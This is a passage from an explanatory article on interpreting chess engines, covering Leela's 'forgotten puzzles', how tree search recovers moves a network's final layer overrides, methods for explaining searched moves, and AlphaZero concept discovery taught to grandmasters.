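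The researchers also measured how closely each of Stockfish's terms tracks certain types of move, because the safety-related terms might simply stand in for captures and checks. Terms that tracked these moves more closely tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, the player's own king safety, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

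Steering at layer 2 was nearly as effective as steering at layer 13. For the forgotten puzzles that layer 2 steering recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds still came in the final layer. The early change hardly strengthened the intermediate solution but made the final layer less likely to override it. This supports the proposed cause, although Sandmann and colleagues don't identify how the network implements the preference.

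Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of different sizes, so forgetting seems common among these networks. The causal tests covered only T82, so the explanation based on safe play remains untested in the others.

### What search recovers

Sandmann and colleagues next ran the full Leela engine, with its ordinary match settings, on the forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they built a version that takes its priors from layer 13 but keeps the full network's value output. A puzzle counts as solved here if the engine plays the correct first move.

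| Node budget | Forgotten puzzles, normal prior | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 prior | Solved puzzles, layer 13 prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Leela solves 0% of the puzzles at one node by definition, because the researchers selected puzzles where the network's top move is wrong. The useful result is that Leela solves more than half of them with only eight nodes.

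On forgotten puzzles, the engine needs more search because of the final layer. It solves more of them with the layer 13 prior at every node limit, though the difference nearly disappears by 2,048 nodes. The final layer helps on the 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves, almost a quarter of which layer 13 alone would get wrong. On these puzzles, a search of only eight nodes makes up for most of the layer 13 prior's shortfall. Across both sets, the final layer corrects about 5,500 wrong choices and replaces about 3,800 correct choices with wrong ones.

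### How the network and the search share the work

The network's value output doesn't indicate a win at the start of most forgotten puzzles either. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning, a 42.1% chance of drawing and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%, so the value output can favour the resulting position in 97.0% of the puzzles even though the prior favours a different move.

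Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low initial estimate to the value output being trained on game results, so that it should reflect the moves the program tends to play. When they averaged the value estimates after each legal move, weighting each by the move's prior, they got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. If the prior gives the winning move too little weight, the value of the current position is likely to be too low.

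Search breaks this connection by making the move and running the network on the new position. In the example with the capture on f1, the value output gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the move, 0.3% after the queen retreats to c8, and 99.8% after the queen captures on f1. The search only has to visit the capture once to get this last evaluation.

The capture's final prior is 5.8%, so under Leela's match settings the search should first try it after about 17 visits to other moves, assuming those moves' average evaluations stay as low as their first ones. About nine more visits would make the capture the most-visited move. A search of 8 nodes would therefore miss the checkmate, but 32 nodes should be enough to find it.

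The search receives only the network's final prior and value, not the solution from layer 12, so it finds the move again by trying it. The intermediate solution can still help if it raises the move's probability in the final prior. The search also gives the network the exact position after the sacrifice, so the network no longer has to infer that position from the one before it.

The raw network plays something else when the search is removed, so in one sense these winning moves do come from search. But the search needs only a few visits to find many of them, and the network had already favoured them internally. The search contributes much less here than in Plaskett's puzzle, where the position still looks lost several moves into the solution.

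The training search also corrects the final layer's choice, giving the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. By the measure that Leela's training uses for the policy, the layer 13 prior is closer to the search result than the final prior is in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones.

The training target therefore doesn't favour safe moves in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues think that T82 most likely never trained on these positions and applies a preference for safe moves that works well in the positions it did train on. Search can correct that preference during a game, but this changes only the move Leela plays, not the network.

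## Why explaining a searched move differs from explaining a single forward pass

In the forgotten puzzle where Black wins by capturing on f1, T82's final layer explains why the raw network retreats its queen, but not why Leela captures when it searches. That choice depends on the value the network returns for the position after the capture.

### One forward pass or hundreds

A forward pass is one computation on one position. Its output depends only on the position and the network, so a researcher can change part of either, run the network again and compare the results.

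A searched move results from hundreds or thousands of forward passes. In a search of 800 visits, T82 would compute about 1.2 billion attention weights, compared with 1.5 million in a single pass, spread over as many as 800 positions. The passes don't share activations, and each one gives the search only a prior and a value. A winning follow-up found during the search can therefore change the program's move without changing the network's activations at the root.

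Suppose researchers patch and probe the network at the root, where sacrifice B has a prior of 1%, and find that it represents the lost piece but not the attack that follows. This would explain why B's prior was so low and why the search took so long to try it. It wouldn't explain why the program played B. The program did so because the network returned a value of 0.50 for the position after the sacrifice, so the researchers would also need to analyse the network's run on that position. If the value rose only six moves later, they would need to analyse its run on the position reached by then.

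Lin and colleagues show how detailed an explanation of a single pass can be. In the position where BT4 underrated a checkmate on h7, they found three features that carry information from d3 to h7 about White's bishop. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the checkmate's prior from 28.75% to 23.35%, and a stronger intervention on the features lowered it to 0.7%. But these features explain only why a search would try the checkmate early, not why it would then play it.

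Analyzing the root explains more when the network and the search agree. If training had already raised B's prior to 55%, the reasons for that prior would explain much of the choice, although the search could still have rejected the move.

### What a printed tree leaves out

Chess programs can print their search results, usually each root move's visit count and average value, along with the principal variation. For B, the printout might give 1,402 visits, an average of 0.50 and a line of eight moves. The printout shows how the program predicts play will continue. If the line ends in checkmate, the rules of chess explain its final value. Otherwise that value comes from another forward pass, and the printout doesn't explain it.

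This was less of a problem with older engines, because a user could break Stockfish 8's evaluation of a position into its handcrafted terms. AlphaZero's value can't be broken down this way. McGrath and colleagues could read many human concepts from its network, but this finding doesn't show which of those concepts determined the value.

The principal variation also leaves out the program's reasons for rejecting other moves. A player who asks why the program didn't play move A needs to see the opponent's best reply to A, which is on a different branch. That branch may be small, and if the search never tried A, the tree contains no reason against it.

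A full explanation of a searched move therefore has several parts:

- the priors of the chosen move and its rivals, which affected when the search tried each of them
- the line that made the chosen move attractive
- the values at the end of that line, and the features of those positions that the network responded to
- the replies that made the rival moves less attractive
- the node budget and settings, since the same program may choose differently with 800 visits and with 2,000.

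### Changing the search to test an explanation

These parts are only candidates until someone checks that the move depends on them. The check is the same in principle as patching, except that the researcher changes the search and reruns it. For example, the researcher might remove a branch, replace a value or stop the search earlier.

The table applies some of these changes to the choice between A and B, with the same simplified settings as before.

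| Change | Budget | Visits to A and B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 598 and 1,402 | B |
| Remove B | 2,000 | 2,000 and 0 | A |
| Lower every value beneath B to 0.20 | 2,000 | 598 and 1,402 | B |
| Lower every value beneath B to 0.14 | 2,000 | About 1,000 each | Nearly a tie |
| Lower only the first value beneath B, to −0.30 | 2,000 | 1,999 and 1 | A |
| Stop earlier | 800 | 598 and 202 | A |
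| Stop earlier, but raise B's prior to 0.05 | 800 | About 60 and 740 | B |

The values beneath B can fall from 0.50 to about 0.14 before the choice changes. So an explanation of the move only has to account for the network rating these positions above about 0.14, which may be easier than accounting for the exact value of 0.50.

At 800 visits, the prior matters because raising it to 0.05 changes the move. At 2,000 visits, the program plays B even with the original prior. The same fact about the network can therefore be needed to explain the move at one search budget and unnecessary at another.

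An early value can direct the rest of the search even though it has almost no weight in the final average, so the researcher has to run the search again to see the effect of changing it. If the network had returned −0.30 on the first visit to B, with its other values unchanged, the search would have gone back to A and not returned to B within 2,000 visits. Making the same change in the finished tree and recalculating the average lowers B's score by less than 0.001, because that value is one of 1,402 beneath B.

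Removing branches one at a time can also make important branches look unimportant. Suppose either of two follow-ups is enough to justify the sacrifice. If the researcher removes one, the search finds the other and the program still plays B. Each follow-up then looks unimportant, although the program would reject B if both were removed. Showing only the principal variation would also give the false impression that B depends on one line.

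Before changing the search, the researcher should run it several times, since the program may not always choose the same move. If the choice changes in a third of those runs, seeing a different move once after removing a branch is weak evidence that the branch affected the choice.

### Methods for explaining search trees

Researchers call the work of explaining searched moves "explainable search". Hendrik Baier and Michael Kaisers used the term as a title in 2020 and published *Towards Explainable MCTS* in 2021. Explainable AI more often deals with a fixed policy, which maps each situation directly to an action, as a network does without search.

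Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, suggest drawing explanations from additions that developers already make to the basic search. They analyse the most popular additions by the kind of explanation each can support, and present a small demonstration. One such addition, Leela's sticky endgames option, could make it possible to explain that a move wins by force, which is more informative than reporting an average of 0.97.

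Kowalski and colleagues want explanations that need no knowledge of the particular game, so the same method could work for chess, Go or a planning task. But such a method can't describe a position in terms a player would use, such as a weak king or a trapped rook. It can show that the search rated a line highly, but the player has to work out what is good about it.

A language model might make the search's statistics easier to understand. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a system that answers questions in ordinary language about a recorded search. It works in four stages:

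1. The system assigns the question to one of a set of categories.
2. It checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence for an answer.
3. If not, it extends the search in the relevant part of the tree.
4. The language model writes an answer from the visits, values and information about risk.

Earlier methods relied on logical rules that people had to write by hand and update for each new problem. Lu and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that a language model can explain this kind of search without such rules.

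The third stage is useful for questions about rejected moves, which the original search may have visited only a few times, but it can change the question being answered. Suppose the search visited move C three times, got three low values and dropped it. The system then adds 500 visits and finds a reply that refutes C. This shows that rejecting C was correct, but the program had not found that reply when it rejected C because of the three low values. An explanation of the decision has to keep the original search record separate from anything the system adds later.

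Neither of these methods is designed to explain what happens inside a neural network. Applied to Leela, they would trace a move back to the network's values but not explain those values. A few researchers have tried to connect the two levels, search and network, by comparing the network's activations along good and bad lines. According to Lin and colleagues, Poupart did this for Leela in 2024 with a method that breaks activations into features. The most developed attempt concerns AlphaZero.

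### Concepts from chosen and rejected lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the published version of the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights for the activations in one layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. Schut's team used the search tree to find these vectors:

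1. Run AlphaZero's search on a position and take the line it considers best for both sides.
2. Take a worse line from the same tree, judged by its value or its visits.
3. Record the network's activations in one layer for every position on the two lines.
4. Find the simplest vector that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected line at every step.

In symbols, the last step is:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T

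- v is the concept vector, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of its weights. Minimising this sum pushes most of the weights to zero.
- z⁺_t is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line.
- z⁻_t is the corresponding list for the rejected line.
- T is the length of the lines.

A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so the calculation also needs a requirement such as a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the layer had only two activations and the required gap were 1. At one step, the chosen line is higher than the rejected line by 2 in the first activation and lower by 1 in the second. At the next step, it is higher by 1 in the first and by 0.5 in the second. The simplest solution is (1, 0), which uses only the first activation.

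Many vectors can fit a comparison between the chosen line and a single rejected line, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line later. These comparisons should remove noise and make it less likely that a vector mixes several concepts. The researchers discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since the program's preference between them might have been arbitrary.

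A plan can also work by avoiding something. If the chosen line prevents the loss of a piece, the relevant concept is stronger in the rejected line, so the researchers reversed the inequality for such cases.

The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, keeping those where two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that distinguishes these versions is probably one AlphaZero learned late. They then concentrated on layer 19, the last layer before the network divides into its two outputs, and layer 23, which belongs to the policy output.

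They chose these layers by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games, 17,184 in all. In each layer, they counted the independent directions that the activations covered. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. At layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw input, the human games covered slightly more, so the difference seems to arise inside the network. But the difference is only 3% to 5%, and a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games could reflect unusual positions rather than a useful idea.

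### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors found this way were useless for teaching. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues tested each vector by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero.

For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, where the vector also scored the chosen line above a rejected one. They then trained a student network to imitate the final network's prior on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student was the latest training snapshot whose top move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the prototypes. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

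After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the remaining students reached levels that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

However, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on the random positions than students trained on random positions. So the students learned something more general than the concept alone, which may be because the prototypes are more instructive positions.

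To measure novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the human games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately, however many directions they used. About 24 of every 1,000 vectors had passed the teachability test, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those, leaving 17 or 18.

This test measures novelty using AlphaZero's network. It can show that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a grandmaster might already know the idea and rarely have a chance to use it. The researchers acknowledge that a new concept may be an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas.

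In this procedure, the search supplies the chosen and rejected lines, but the student learns to match the final network's prior. The test compares the two networks' top moves without search, so it doesn't measure whether the student could find the move AlphaZero chooses with search.

### Qc1 and a delayed queen sacrifice

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are close to Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, a retreat that prepares to move White's pieces to the other side of the board. The plan gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board.

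Qc1 is surprising to humans. We would need the network's prior to know whether the network also gave the move a low probability. Explaining why the program chose it would also require knowing what the search found after the rook capture, since the natural attack must have led to something worse.

Another prototype shows more clearly how the reason for a move can lie far ahead. The grandmaster who attempted it wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop but stands better because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost.

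This comparison resembles the test of changing a leaf. The queen sacrifice works only if one pawn is on the right square, and the bishop's detour puts it there. An analysis of the network at the root might find that it tends to favor moves that provoke pawn moves. But White doesn't commit to the sacrifice until eight moves after the bishop goes to g5, on the ninth move of the line. In T82, Cruz found that the evidence for look-ahead was already weak at the seventh move. AlphaZero's network is different, but a search can reach such a position no matter how far the network itself looks ahead.

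In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and, in one line, sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king ten moves later. The researchers say both puzzles involve improving the position of the pieces while using tactics to serve a long-term plan, but they admit that the exact link between the puzzles may not be obvious. A separate analysis connected the concept with two that have human names, gaining space and recapturing pieces.

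### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage.

First, the grandmasters tried to solve puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines from the search. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint's protocol limits AlphaZero's searches to 10,000 simulations.

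| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved, although the last one's gain, which the paper gives as 6%, comes from a single extra puzzle. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. On the concept that includes the bishop's detour, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

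The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describes it as statistically significant. But the published counts of eight gains, three ties and two losses, with 11 more correct answers in total, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error. A cruder test that counts only gains and losses gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if both were equally likely.

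Chance differences in puzzle difficulty could also explain some of the pattern. The grandmaster who scored lowest at the start gained most, supplying five of the 11 extra correct answers, and the one who scored highest gained least. This would happen if some of them had received harder puzzles in the first stage than in the last.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who saw lines for unrelated concepts. The grandmasters could therefore have improved by learning a general lesson, such as looking for slow and unnatural moves in puzzles chosen by AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players of this strength, who look for such moves anyway. The students in the earlier test had shown a similar general improvement. The study is only a proof of concept, which is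 how the researchers present it.

The grandmasters saw lines from the search tree, not the vectors, and had to work out for themselves why the final positions were good. World champions can often do this, so a printed tree may be enough for them but not for a club player. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would help show why rival moves fail, which a principal variation leaves out.

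### Whether the concept is the reason for the move

A concept vector can separate AlphaZero's chosen lines from its rejected ones without having caused the choice. The search uses only the network's priors and values, along with visit counts, so the concept can affect the move only if it influences the network's outputs.

Finding a vector that separates two lines is also easy. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and a pair of lines supplies only one condition for each step, so some vector will almost always satisfy all the conditions. The better evidence is that the same vector also separates the lines in other positions and that a student can learn from those positions. This suggests that the positions have something in common, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero chose its moves because of that common feature.

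The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* includes a test that strengthens a concept inside the network and measures the effect on the network's output. The researchers ran this test only on the policy output and only for themes that people had already labelled, so it didn't cover the newly discovered concepts or the search. The appendix offers an intuition for why the method uses both the network and the search, but no experiment to separate their roles.

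The distinction affects how Schut and colleagues interpret move 37. They list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They concentrate on the last two and cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines. But without AlphaGo's search records, we can't rule out that much of the move's strength came from computation. A human expert who had explored the same continuations might have found it with ordinary knowledge of Go.

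To test the Qc1 concept directly, a researcher could remove its vector from the network's activations throughout the search and check whether AlphaZero still plays the move. The researcher would compare the result with the effect of removing random vectors of the same size, a control like the one Sandmann and colleagues used when they steered T82. Removing the concept only at the root would show whether the move depends on the concept's effect on the prior there. Removing it only from positions further down the tree would show whether it guides the later moves or makes the final positions look good. A vector from layer 23 could directly affect only the priors, because that layer doesn't feed the value output.
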